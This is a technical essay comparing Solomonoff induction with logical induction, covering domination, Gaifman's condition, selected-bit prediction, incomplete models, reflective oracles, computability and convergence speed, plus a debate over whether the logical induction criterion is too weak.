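A predictor that conditions P∞ on the bits seen so far inherits the guarantees of Solomonoff induction. By the domination inequality, its total loss on any string is at most log₂(1/C) bits more than M's. If some machine's code word is c bits long, the predictor's regret against that machine is at most c + log₂(1/C) bits. On every computable sequence, the probability it assigns to the correct next bit approaches 1. It also loses no probability, since its probabilities for 0 and 1 always add up to 1.

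Because P∞ strictly dominates M, it has an advantage on some uncomputable sequences. If we draw a separating sequence at random from P∞, M's total loss will, with probability 1, eventually exceed that of P∞ by any amount we choose. But P∞ is limit-computable, so someone with a halting oracle can apply Putnam's construction to it and produce a limit-computable sequence that P∞ never learns.

These guarantees hold for the limit P∞, but not for the distribution P_n on any particular day. Each P_n of a universal inductor is computable, and no computable distribution dominates M. In the construction based on TradingFirm, P_n treats every bit after position f(n) as a fair coin toss, so every P_n gives the infinite sequence 0000… probability zero, although P∞ gives it a positive probability.

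Putnam's argument still applies if we use a later distribution as more data arrive, because any computable schedule for doing so gives a computable predictor. For example, if we predict bit n + 1 by conditioning P_n on the first n bits, there is a computable sequence on which the correct bit never gets a probability above ½. The same is true if we wait until day 2^n before predicting bit n + 1.

### How much the limits of different inductors can differ

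Any two versions of M dominate each other, because each universal machine can imitate the other. Whether the same is true of universal inductors has been an open question since the first account of them, and nobody seems to have published an answer. If P∞ and P′∞ are the limits of two universal inductors, the question is whether some ε > 0 always satisfies

P′∞(σ) > ε·P∞(σ) for every finite string σ.

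In the long run, the answer matters only for data from uncomputable sources, where one inductor might learn something that the other never does. If the source is computable, the predictions of both limits converge to the true probabilities, because both dominate M.

The limits of universal inductors can differ almost arbitrarily on strings of any fixed length. For any way of giving those strings positive fractions that add up to 1, some universal inductor has exactly those fractions as its limiting probabilities. This makes the limits dense under weak convergence, in which distributions get close to each other if their probabilities for each finite string do.

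The proof adds one more trader to TradingFirm, which buys a string when its price is below the chosen probability and sells it when the price is above. If the chosen probabilities were correct, this trader's average gain could never be negative. MarketMaker limits the trader's gains on every string. Since the average gain is at least zero and gives every string a positive weight, the trader's losses are limited too, so it needs no budget. If the price of a string settled at 20 cents when its chosen probability was 30%, the trader would buy some every day and gain without limit if that string were the true one. MarketMaker prevents this, so the price has to settle at 30 cents.

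The problem of the ten 0s that Neth raised against Solomonoff induction therefore applies here too. There is a universal inductor whose limit gives 99 percent probability to a 1 after ten 0s. It would still learn the sequence 0000… eventually, but the criterion gives no reason to prefer an inductor that expects another 0.

There are also distributions that no limit comes close to under a stricter definition of closeness, which requires the probabilities of all sets of infinite sequences to be close. One example is a distribution that gives probability 1 to a single infinite sequence that is not limit-computable. Every universal inductor's limit gives that sequence probability 0. If one gave it a positive probability, then after enough of its bits, the rest of the sequence would have a conditional probability above ½. We could then find each later bit by choosing the more probable one, so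 the sequence would be limit-computable after all.

The average of two logical inductors need not be a logical inductor. In *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, SamEisenstat asked whether averages of their *limits* are always limits of logical inductors. A reply argued that they are not, because there are only countably many programs, and so only countably many limits, but two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages. The exchange left open whether every average with computable weights is the limit of some logical inductor.

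### The price: no certainty from instances

Gaifman's requirement on generalisation, now known as Gaifman's condition, is that

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = the limit of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)) as n grows.

A logical inductor's limiting beliefs, P∞, don't satisfy the requirement that a reasoner certain of every instance of a generalisation also be certain of the generalisation. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a logical inductor over it becomes certain, for each n, that no proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols, but its limiting probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent is below 1. The remaining probability goes to completions of the theory in which a proof of a contradiction exists but has a "nonstandard" length, greater than every ordinary number.

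The proof of density also works for inductors over a theory, so this limiting probability can be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1. For example, one logical inductor over arithmetic ends up 99 percent confident that arithmetic is consistent, and another only 1 percent. The logical induction criterion allows both, though most mathematicians would find the second hard to accept.

Requiring Gaifman's condition as well would make the beliefs impossible to approximate. Mercier and colleagues prove that any coherent distribution over Peano arithmetic that satisfies it must give probability 1 to every true sentence about the whole numbers and 0 to every false one. If "for every x, ψ(x)" is true and each ψ(x) is a simple calculation, every instance is provable and has probability 1, so by Gaifman's condition the generalisation does too. Repeating this step extends the result to sentences with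 any number of layers of "for every" and "there is". Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true sentences. Every limit-computable set has a formula that defines it, so no series of computable guesses can converge to this distribution.

A weaker requirement is certainty about true Π₁ sentences, which are generalisations whose instances a program can check, such as Goldbach's conjecture. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", such as the claim that there is always a larger pair of twin primes. Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this requirement in 2013. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *New report* (2014), they proved that a computable process that converges to certainty about true Π₁ sentences, and meets some plausible coherence conditions, must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities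 to some short, true Π₂ sentences.

A program that reacts to the reasoner's own probabilities makes the conflict clear. Let s be the Π₂ sentence "program q prints infinitely many symbols". Program q checks the reasoner's probability for s each day. It prints its first symbol when the probability is below 1, its second on a later day when the probability is below ½, its third on a day after that when the probability is below ⅓, and so on.

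1. Suppose the probability of s has a positive limit, such as 30 percent. From some day on it stays above ¼, so q prints only finitely many symbols and s is false.
2. In that case there is a number m such that "q never prints more than m symbols" is true. This is a Π₁ sentence, so the reasoner becomes certain of it. It contradicts s, so the probability of s must tend to 0, which conflicts with the supposition in step 1.
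3. The limit is therefore 0. But then the probability eventually falls below every fraction 1/k, so q prints infinitely many symbols and s is true.

The reasoner ends up assigning probability 0 to a true sentence. No sound theory can refute a true sentence, so this violates non-dogmatism. The only coherence condition the argument uses is that the reasoner's limiting probabilities for two contradictory sentences add up to at most 1.

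Any convergent, computable process must therefore give up either non-dogmatism or certainty about true Π₁ sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues keep non-dogmatism. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues gave up computability instead, with a distribution over sentences that satisfies Gaifman's condition but has no computable approximation. For a reasoner that has to learn from proofs, non-dogmatism seems the better property to keep. A logical inductor whose probability for a true generalisation converges to 90 percent can still condition on it as a new axiom. If the probability converged to 0, conditioning on the sentence would be undefined in the limit.

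## Predicting part of an environment that is otherwise unpredictable

The convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction assumes that a computable distribution generates all the data. An environment can have simple regularities without meeting this condition. Suppose that each bit in an even position equals the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11, but no computable distribution generates the bits in odd positions. A person could still quickly learn to predict the bits in even positions.

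### Why the usual guarantees miss the even bits

Each hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture must assign a probability to every bit, so a hypothesis that includes the copying rule must also predict the odd bits. One such hypothesis, C, treats them as tosses of a fair coin. C is right about the even bits, but neither C nor any other computable hypothesis is the true source of the data, so the convergence theorem does not apply.

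The regret bound still holds, but it limits only the total loss. C loses one bit on each odd bit and nothing on the even bits, so it loses n bits over n pairs. Solomonoff induction therefore loses at most n bits plus a constant. If it happens to predict some odd bits better than chance and saves 50 bits of loss there, it could lose 50 bits on the even bits without violating the bound. It could also keep making errors on the even bits forever if it keeps saving on the odd bits.

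A trader can bet on the copying rule without predicting the odd bits. Suppose a market prices the sentence "the next two bits are equal" at 80 cents at the start of every pair. The trader buys one share, waits for both bits, and collects $1. It never has more than 80 cents at risk and gains 20 cents each time, so it exploits the market. The logical induction criterion applies to each trader separately, so good prices for the odd bits can't make up for bad prices on the copying rule.

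### Observations that no program can compute

The original definition of a logical inductor doesn't cover this example, because it requires a computable deductive process. A trader's program receives only the number of the day. To use what has been proved so far, it has to rerun the deductive process, and no program can rerun a sensor or a coin toss. The theorem on conditioning a universal inductor similarly requires an efficiently computable list of sentences.

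The fix is to give the trader's program everything the deductive process listed up to the previous day. The program still outputs an ordinary trading strategy, and it counts as efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the day number plus the total length of the list. The definition of exploitation and the algorithm need only corresponding changes.

To represent a sensor, we add a symbol S to the language, where S(n) means that the sensor's nth bit is 1. On day n, the process lists either S(n) or its negation, along with any new theorems. The market can then price sentences that combine observation and mathematics, such as "the sensor's nth bit is 1 exactly when the nth digit of π is odd".

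This version also handles random observations. Suppose each bit independently has a 70 percent chance of being 1, and the market always prices the next bit at 50 cents. A trader that buys one share each time gains 50 cents on a 1 and loses 50 cents on a 0, averaging a gain of 20 cents per share. It may lose many times at first, but with probability 1 its worst loss is finite and its gains grow without limit. The guarantee now holds only with probability 1, because the sensor could report nothing but 0s.

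### Solomonoff induction on selected bits

Whether Solomonoff induction learns the even bits was an open question for about six years. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that the normalised version does and that M itself can fail to. They were interested in classification, where a predictor sees images of handwritten characters, each followed by its correct label. A simple rule may connect the images to the labels even if no computable distribution generates the images.

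Their theorem concerns a program f that reads the bits so far and either predicts the next one or abstains. If f makes infinitely many predictions on a particular sequence, all of them correct, then the probability that normalised Solomonoff induction assigns to the correct bit tends to 1 at the positions where f predicts. In the example, f abstains on odd-numbered bits and predicts that each even-numbered bit will equal the one before it.

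The proof compares two weights for a string y. M(y) counts every program whose output *begins* with y, while the smaller m(y) counts only programs that print exactly y and halt. Let x be the bits so far, c the correct next bit and w the wrong one.

1. Take any program whose output begins with xw. We can run f alongside it and stop the output at the first disagreement, which comes at w. This turns the program into one that prints exactly xw and halts, so M(xw) is at most a constant times m(xw).
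2. Changing the last bit of a string adds only a fixed length to a program that prints it. So m(xw) is at most a constant times m(xc).
3. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky had shown that along every infinite sequence, the ratio of m to M tends to zero. So m(xc)/M(xc) tends to zero, and by the first two steps M(xw)/M(xc) does too.

Normalised Solomonoff induction divides all the probability between c and w, so the probability of c must tend to 1. The proof places no condition on the bits where f abstains.

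For M itself, the probability of the wrong bit also tends to zero, but M can leave some probability unassigned. To build a sequence on which M keeps doing so, Lattimore and colleagues first choose a number k and start with the empty string. They repeatedly search for a one-bit extension with weight above 2^(−k) and add the opposite bit. Each step removes at least 2^(−k) of the remaining weight, so the process must stop at a string z whose two extensions each weigh at most 2^(−k). But a program can produce z from k alone, so M(z) is at least 1/k², up to a constant factor. For large k, almost all the weight of z therefore belongs to programs that print nothing further.

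Joining such strings for suitable, growing values of k and then doubling every bit gives a sequence that obeys the copying rule, but on which M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. The failure is mild, because that probability stays above some positive constant while the probability of the wrong bit converges to 0. Anyone who picks the more probable bit will therefore get every even bit right from some point on.

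The theorem also requires f to either predict or abstain at every point of the sequence, which some predictors fail to do. Suppose the nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 otherwise. A predictor could run the nth program and predict a 1 if it halts, but if the nth program never halts, the predictor would run forever without abstaining. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their result fails for predictors of this kind. They also left open how fast the predictions converge, and whether the theorem extends to patterns that involve chance, such as even bits that copy the odd ones 90 percent of the time.

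Their result is broader than the guarantee for logical inductors in that the program f can take any amount of time, whereas a trader has to run in polynomial time.

### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) builds partial knowledge into the definition of a hypothesis. An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions over infinite sequences that is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The copying rule corresponds to the set of all distributions in which each even bit equals the bit before it. The odd bits can have any distribution, computable or not.

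Incomplete models can also restrict probabilities without fixing them. Suppose a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, and 30 percent of the time it malfunctions and reports one of the three at random. Whatever the sensor is measuring, each report has a probability of at least 10 percent. These lower bounds form an incomplete model, and another might specify only that the next number will be odd.

Kosoy's main theorem is that, for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that contains the true distribution, even if several do.

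The proof adapts the market from logical induction, with traders renamed gamblers. If a forecast lies outside a convex set, some bet has a positive expected gain under every distribution in the set. For example, if the forecast gives the faulty sensor a 4 percent chance of reporting 0, a gambler can pay 4 cents for a bet on 0 that is worth at least 10 cents on average. As in logical induction, the gamblers limit their open bets, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some forecasts prevent them from profiting as a group. Kosoy doesn't address how to compute these forecasts.

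The theorem's notion of convergence treats two forecasts as close if they give nearly equal expected values to every quantity that depends mainly on the next few observations. These observations are counted from the current time, since otherwise all forecasts would converge trivially by agreeing about the past. For the copying rule, convergence in this sense implies that, for any fixed k, the forecaster's probability that the pair k places ahead will match tends to 1. The forecaster assigns this probability before seeing either bit of the pair.

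Bayesian convergence is stronger when it applies, because a Bayesian whose list includes the true distribution eventually makes reliable forecasts about the entire future. An incomplete-model forecaster might, after n bits, treat each later pair as matching independently with probability 1 − 1/n. The probability it assigns to the next ten pairs all matching would tend to 1 as n grows, as the theorem requires, but the probability it assigns to *all* future pairs matching would always be zero.

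Online learning already had a method for part of this problem, called "sleeping experts", in which each expert predicts only in certain rounds. Predicting the next copied bit is a special case. Kosoy's framework also covers experts that predict only some property of an observation, and it covers longer-range forecasts.

### Feeding theorems to the universal prior

Mathematics is another environment with many simple patterns but no computable description of the whole. If Solomonoff induction could learn all these patterns, logical induction might seem unnecessary. cousin_it (2018) argued for this view in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, building on an earlier proposal by Abram Demski.

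In this proposal, we number the sentences of arithmetic and search through all proofs in order of length. We condition M on the Nth bit being 1 when the search proves sentence N, and 0 when it refutes it. We don't need to know the earlier bits to do this. According to cousin_it, M would learn every computable regularity among the provable sentences, including the rule that B is provable whenever A and "if A then B" are. It would then predict results long before the proof search reached them.

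Kosoy asked in the comments for a proof. The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues covers only predicting a bit once all earlier bits are known. Nobody had shown that if a computable rule makes two future bits equal, Solomonoff induction would give them the same probability before seeing either. In a market, a trader can push the two probabilities together by buying the cheaper bit and selling the more expensive one.

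cousin_it then retracted the claim and gave a counterexample to the intuition behind it. Take a mixture that gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, all even bits are 0 and the odd bits are random. Under the second, all odd bits are 0 and the even bits are random. The statement "all even bits are 0" starts with probability ½. Suppose the data are all 0s. The first bit favours the second hypothesis, so the probability of the statement drops to ⅓. The second bit favours the first hypothesis and returns it to ½. The probability alternates between these two values forever, although every observation agrees with the statement.

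The universal prior includes a program that prints only 0s, so it does not fail on this sequence. But Scott Garrabrant replied that if Solomonoff induction learns such patterns, it does so because of closure properties of its class of hypotheses, not because of how it combines them. His example adds one uncomputable hypothesis, H, to the mixture. Suppose H predicts every odd bit correctly and copies correctly in three pairs out of four. In the fourth, it gives the correct even bit a probability of only 10 percent.

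Over four pairs, C gives the data a probability of 1/16, because it guesses four odd bits, while H gives it 1/10. The weight of H relative to C therefore grows by a factor of 1.6 every four pairs. In a mixture of C and H, the probability of the correct even bit in every fourth pair falls towards 10 percent and stays there. The mixture has a very good total loss but never learns the copying rule.

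If H were computable, the full mixture would also include a corrected version that makes the same predictions as H on the odd bits and always copies on the even ones. This version would outperform H without limit. Closure here means that the class contains the repaired form of each flawed hypothesis. A logical inductor doesn't depend on closure. Even if we add any number of bad traders to the market, the trader that bets on the copying rule will still profit whenever the rule is underpriced.

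cousin_it objected that this was a complaint about Bayesian reasoning in general, and Garrabrant agreed, with the qualification that it applies only when the prior gives the real world probability zero. For mathematics, that qualification removes little, since M gives no weight to the set of completions of arithmetic. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a similar problem for computable priors, which contain no correct hypothesis about arithmetic. Their probabilities can swing wildly as proofs accumulate.

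Wei Dai raised a different objection in the same discussion. A short program could search all proofs up to length 10^100, print the answers it finds, and toss a coin for the other sentences. Its output would match every answer a realistic proof search could find, so M would give most of its weight to programs like this one. M's success at predicting theorems would then depend on the assumption that somebody has already done the search. cousin_it suggested using a prior that also penalises slow programs.

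### Scoring all the answers together

Limiting the running time does not remove the weakness that Garrabrant described. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts from 2015, includes a failed attempt to adapt Solomonoff induction to mathematical questions under a time limit. The method samples programs, favoring short ones, until it finds one that has correctly answered every question checked so far, then uses that program to answer the next question.

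*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) gives an example in which this goes wrong. In a simplified version, two unknown bits, x and y, are fixed by calculation, but to any fast program each looks like a coin that gives a 1 a third of the time. An early question is whether x and y differ, and the right probability is 4/9. A much later question is whether y is a 1. By then x is easy to compute, and the right probability for y is ⅓.

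If x is 0, x and y differ exactly when y is 1, so the two questions have the same answer. A program that guesses the first answer and repeats it for the second has to guess correctly only once, whereas a program that makes two separate guesses has to guess correctly twice. Most surviving programs therefore repeat their first answer, and the method gives y a probability of 4/9. If x is 1, most surviving programs reverse their first answer, and the probability is 5/9. Over an endless series of such questions, the estimates keep switching between 4/9 and 5/9 and never settle at ⅓.

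The early answer was a guess and gives no information about y, but the method rewards programs for their total score across all the questions. Garrabrant suspected, without a formal proof, that every method that samples programs by length and total score has this flaw.

A better method treats each kind of question separately. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) considers a sequence of powers of 3 that are far too large to calculate. By Benford's law, about 30.1 percent of the numbers in many natural sequences start with a 1. A method passes the paper's test if the probability it gives that the nth number in the sequence starts with a 1 tends to this figure as n grows.

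Their algorithm looks at simple sets of sentences that contain the one in question and measures how often sentences in the overlaps of these sets have turned out to be provable. It chooses a probability that fits these frequencies, giving more weight to large samples and simple sets. Assuming that no fast program finds a further pattern in the digits, the algorithm passes the test. Nobody knew whether its probabilities converged for independent sentences. Logical inductors, introduced the following year, learn such frequencies, and their probabilities converge for every sentence.

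### An environment that contains the predictor

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, but its convergence theorem covers only computable environments. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an environment that contains another Solomonoff predictor, or one that reacts to the predictor's own forecasts. *Embedded Agency* compares the second case to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. In this case, it can be contradictory to assume that the true environment is among the predictor's hypotheses.

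Game theorists call the missing condition a grain of truth: each player assigns positive probability to what the others will actually do. Ordinary programs can't achieve this by simulating each other, because each simulation would contain another and none would finish. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this problem by using reflective oracles. A program can query such an oracle about whether any program, including itself, outputs 1 with probability above p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

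For example, suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output a 1 with probability above ½, and then does the opposite of the prediction. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs a 1 with probability exactly ½, so there is no contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists for any finite set of outputs.

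*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to extend Solomonoff's prior to agents that are part of the world they predict. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The hypothesis class includes universes that contain other agents of the same kind, so the grain of truth condition holds and the agents can make consistent predictions about each other.

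An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the players are identical copies and each expects the other to choose as it does, both will cooperate. The prior also favours universes with similar agents, because one program can describe them all.

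This approach restores the Bayesian assumption by enlarging the class of hypotheses until it contains the true universe. It requires agents that have unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs, a limitation that *Embedded Agency* points out for reflective oracles in general.

An incomplete model doesn't need to describe the predictor. Kosoy's theorem holds even when the observations depend on the forecasts. Suppose the odd bits are set by Putnam's construction, so that the forecaster always does badly on them, and each even bit copies the odd bit before it. The even bits still follow the rule, so the forecasts for them still converge to certainty.

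## Computability, running time and speed of learning compared

Under the standard definitions, Solomonoff induction is uncomputable and logical induction is computable, and people often summarise the difference between them this way. M's predictions are only limit-computable, while LIA computes each day's prices in a finite time. However, changing the time limits can make Solomonoff induction computable or logical induction uncomputable.

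### Adding and removing time limits

Solomonoff induction becomes computable if we stop every program after a fixed number of steps. Logical induction would no longer be computable if it had to resist every trader whose program always gives an answer, however long it takes, because for any computable market, one of these traders can run the market's program and bet against its prices.

An uncomputable market can resist them. Suppose LIA could consult a halting oracle, which determines whether any given program halts. On day n, it would use the oracle to find which of the first n traders' programs will output a strategy, run those programs to the end, and set prices as usual. The existence proof applies unchanged. Anything a program can compute with a halting oracle is limit-computable, so these prices are at the same level of computability as Solomonoff induction's predictions.

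| | Time limit on each program | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of programs | computable | limit-computable |
| Market of traders | computable | limit-computable |

The unlimited market would not price every provable sentence correctly on the first day, even though a trader could search for a proof for as long as necessary, because the criterion forbids only unlimited gains. A trader that computes the right answers starts with a small weight, and prices move towards its answers as other traders lose their money. Eventually, though, the market would stop pricing distant digits of π as if they were random. The price of "the Ack(n,n)th digit is a 7" on day n would get close to $1 or $0, whichever is right, instead of 10 cents. The time limit on traders leaves a logical inductor uncertain about calculations nobody has done, and the theory was meant to describe that uncertainty.

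The usual summary also compares a final set of beliefs, M, with a series of approximations, P_n. The counterpart of M is P∞, which no program can compute either, and the counterpart of P_n is the estimate of M from the programs that have finished by step n. M is slightly closer to being computable than P∞, because a program can approximate M from below but cannot do so for P∞.

So the objection to the summary is correct. Under any time limit, the methods still differ in how they combine hypotheses. A mixture weights each program by its total loss on all the data, while a market lets a trader profit from one kind of error without trading on anything else.

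### Putnam's argument applied to a market

Putnam proved that every computable predictor, including a logical inductor's daily prices, fails on some computable sequence. One such sequence for a logical inductor over arithmetic has bit n equal to 1 if the price of "bit n is 1" on day n is below 50 cents, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute this sequence by running the inductor.

These sentences are the self-referential ones for which the price tends to 50 cents. The bit is 1 if the price is 49 cents and 0 if the price is 51 cents, so in both cases the market gave the correct bit a probability of 49 percent. The market's log loss is therefore at least one bit every day. As the price approaches 50 cents, the loss approaches one bit, the smallest that Putnam's construction allows. A predictor that always gave a probability of 90 percent would lose about 3.3 bits a day on the sequence constructed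 against it.

The market therefore predicts about as well as a fair coin on a sequence that a program can print, while M's total loss on that sequence is at most the program's length.

This doesn't contradict provability induction, which requires an efficiently computable sequence of sentences that are all provable. The sentences "bit n is 1" are quick to write down, but some are provable and others are refutable. To list only true statements, a program would need the market's price each day to choose between "bit n is 1" and "bit n is 0". No polynomial-time program can find this price for every n, because a trader could use such a program to learn each bit in advance and gain at least 50 cents per bet. Therefore, no logical inductor over arithmetic can compute its own prices in polynomial time.

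The market fails only at predicting bit n by day n, and it learns each bit later. Once the deductive process has settled bit 100, for example, the price of that bit moves to $1 or $0, and P∞ is right about every bit.

Sterkenburg distinguishes two senses in which a predictor could be universal. It is universally reliable if it converges on every computable pattern, and universally optimal if it does about as well as any possible prediction method. He compares the second aim to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's hope of showing that induction succeeds whenever success is possible.

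Solomonoff induction is reliable in this sense but not computable. A logical inductor is computable, but its daily prices are reliable only for efficiently computable patterns. For example, if a polynomial-time program can output the nth bit of a sequence, the statements giving the correct value of each bit form an efficiently computable list of theorems, and their prices tend to $1.

Sterkenburg points out that the mixture of all computable measures does as well as any computable predictor but is not itself computable. If only computable methods are possible, the mixture is not one of them. Logical inductors have a similar problem, since they need more than polynomial time to withstand every polynomial-time trader. This seems less serious, because a slow program can still be run.

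### How many errors, and when

Suppose a computable source μ generates the data, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for it. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, give Solomonoff's classic guarantee as

expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

The squared error at each step is the squared difference between M's probability and the true one, summed over the two possible bits. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total over an infinite sequence is at most about 693. So on average, M's probability is off by more than 10 percentage points on at most about 69,300 steps.

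The guarantee limits the number of errors but not when they happen. For example, a sequence might be all 0s until some program q halts and all 1s afterwards. After enough 0s, M predicts another 0, so if q halts at step one trillion, M makes a mistake then. No program can calculate, for every q, a step after which M makes no more mistakes. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running q up to that step, or up to the point where M has learned to predict 0s if that is later. If q had not halted by then, it never would, because a switch to 1s would cause another mistake.

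Logical inductors have the same limitation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence φ and every ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. Suppose a program could. We could then run two searches for any sentence φ:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. For ε = ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, look for a day after the calculated one on which the price is still 1 − ε or less.

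If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If φ is not provable, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below $1, so the second search succeeds. Together, the two searches would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible. The same argument applies to provability induction, because repeating φ every day gives an efficiently computable sequence.

So neither method has a computable deadline, and the important difference is the number of errors. LIA limits how much each trader can win, which indirectly limits how often the market can repeat a mistake. If we weight traders by program length, as Solomonoff induction does, to make the comparison fair, a trader with a program of ℓ bits and a budget of b dollars can win less than 3 · 2^(ℓ+b) dollars.

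Suppose a trader with a 1,000-bit program and a $1 budget gains 20 cents whenever the market underprices a certain kind of theorem. The trader could win more than 10^302 of these bets before reaching the limit. By comparison, on a sequence generated by a 1,000-bit program, M gives the correct next bit a probability of ½ or less at most 1,000 times.

Even this limit counts only bets that have paid off. A trader that holds one share at a time must wait for each proof before betting again, and the market can misprice every theorem in between without losing more to this trader. Smaller, overlapping bets would speed this up, but the criterion sets no deadline for the market to correct the error.

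### What the prices cost

Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time for LIA, because the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They call it "abysmal" and don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They think LIA should be compared with Solomonoff induction, not with belief propagation, an efficient method for calculating probabilities in a network of related variables.

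"Logical Induction" predicts a trade-off between the time a market needs to compute each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge, but leaves it to others to quantify. The number of days alone can be misleading. If one market's prices on day n are another's prices on day 2^n, a price that settles after a million days in the second market settles after about 20 days in the first, but reaching it takes just as much computation.

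LIA also can't direct its computing time toward a particular question. A mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture would study statements that might imply or refute it, but LIA has no way to spend more time on such statements. Garrabrant and colleagues list this among their open problems.

### Ruining day 23

A logical inductor remains a logical inductor even if we set all its prices on day 23 to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property closure under finite perturbations.

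A trader can make money on day 23 by buying "1+1=2" at a price of zero, but its extra gain is finite because its order for any one day is finite. The proof is harder for later days, when a trader's strategy may refer to day 23 prices. Suppose some trader T exploits the ruined market. We can build a second trader by replacing every reference to a day 23 price in T's formulas with zero. From day 24 on, this trader places the same orders in the original market as T does in the ruined one. Their net worths differ by at most a fixed amount, so the second trader exploits the original market, which is impossible.

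The same argument works if the prices are bad for the first trillion days, so no finite record of prices can show whether a market satisfies the criterion.

Changing finitely many of M's predictions also preserves domination of M, as long as no bit gets probability zero. If we alter M so that it gives one correct bit a probability of 1/1,000, its total loss rises by at most 10 bits, and the regret bound worsens by up to the same amount. The logical induction criterion contains no number that would worsen in this way after a day of bad predictions.

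### Does the criterion ask too little?

One critic of logical induction argued that such a tolerant definition can't pick out methods that reason well in practice. The criterion separates limited gains from unlimited ones, but it doesn't measure how large the gains become or how soon the market corrects its errors. The theorems that follow from it concern one pattern at a time. Only finitely many traders have joined LIA on any given day, so there may be no guarantee yet for a particular pattern.

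The critic compared LIA's arbitrary list of traders to solving an equation by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order. That method eventually gets as close to the solution as anyone could want, but nobody would use it instead of Newton's method, which also gets that close and does so by following the slope of a curve towards the point where it crosses zero.

The critic also imagined a version of LIA that stops admitting traders after some extremely large number. It would no longer satisfy the criterion, but its prices would match LIA's for longer than a human lifetime. The general theorems therefore can't be the reason to expect good prices within that time.

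A defender replied that no learner can meet one deadline for all patterns, because two hypotheses may agree for a billion days and no data can separate them until they differ. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem on Bayesian convergence is a classic even though it gives no rates either. The comparison with fractions also omits the difficulty of the proof, since trying every fraction obviously works, while proving that a market can satisfy the criterion took real effort. Each guarantee depends on particular traders, so a market using the shortened list keeps the guarantees that depend on traders it has already admitted. The defender also pointed to the limit on each trader's winnings as the kind of finite guarantee the critic wanted.

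We can shorten the list in Solomonoff induction too. If we drop every program longer than 10^100 bits, the method is no longer universal, though again nobody would notice. It still has a useful guarantee for the programs that remain, since its loss exceeds that of a 1,000-bit program by at most 1,000 bits. By contrast, LIA's limit allows a trader of the same length 10^302 winning bets. The critic therefore seems right about the criterion, and the finite limit helps only for traders with very short programs or a large weight.

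Both sides agreed that a market with a well-chosen order of traders would be worth studying. The obvious choice is to order traders by program length, though it is unclear whether markets based on different programming languages would then have similar prices.

### Bounded versions of both methods

Bounded oracle induction rebuilds the market using a reflective oracle that gives reliable answers only about programs that finish within a time limit. On day t, the algorithm outputs a random string of bits, and the probabilities of the possible strings are that day's prices.

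1. With probability 2^(−t−3), it tosses a fair coin for every bit, so that no string has probability zero.
2. Otherwise, it chooses a random program as the trader and a random budget, where a budget of b has probability about 2^(−b).
3. The trader outputs a statement about the bits, such as "the first bit is a 1".
4. The algorithm draws a string from its own distribution for the day, conditioned on that statement. If the trader might exceed its budget or breaks a rule, the algorithm ignores the statement.

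Step 4 refers to the distribution that the algorithm is still defining. The oracle makes this possible by giving consistent answers about the algorithm's own output. These answers replace MarketMaker's search for prices.

Each trader in effect stakes $1 a day. If the day's probability that the first bit is 1 is 40 percent, a trader that bets on 1 gets back $2.50 if right and nothing if wrong, the same as if it had bought two and a half shares at 40 cents each. No trader that runs within the time limit can exploit the resulting market.

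Most of the traders in the original proofs fit this format, but those for conditioning and for unbiasedness with feedback need changes, because they may risk too much in a single day. Whether the changes are possible was left as a conjecture. Computing prices can also still be slow, because the method uses the oracle to find out whether any string satisfies a given statement, and nobody knows a way to do this that is always fast.

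For Solomonoff induction, a 2025 post, *From SLT to AIT*, derives error bounds that hold under limits on time and memory. The task is to predict a yes-or-no label for each input, for example whether a photo shows a dog. The mixture contains only programs up to a certain length that finish within the limits. For every program p in the mixture,

total expected error ≤ p's total expected error + the length of p's shortest version.

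If a 200-bit program loses 5,000 bits on 10,000 labels, the mixture loses at most 5,200 bits. Switching to another universal machine raises this bound by the length of a program that simulates the first machine, provided we also allow the extra time and memory the simulation needs. The mixture is computable, but trying every 200-bit program would take more than 10^60 runs.

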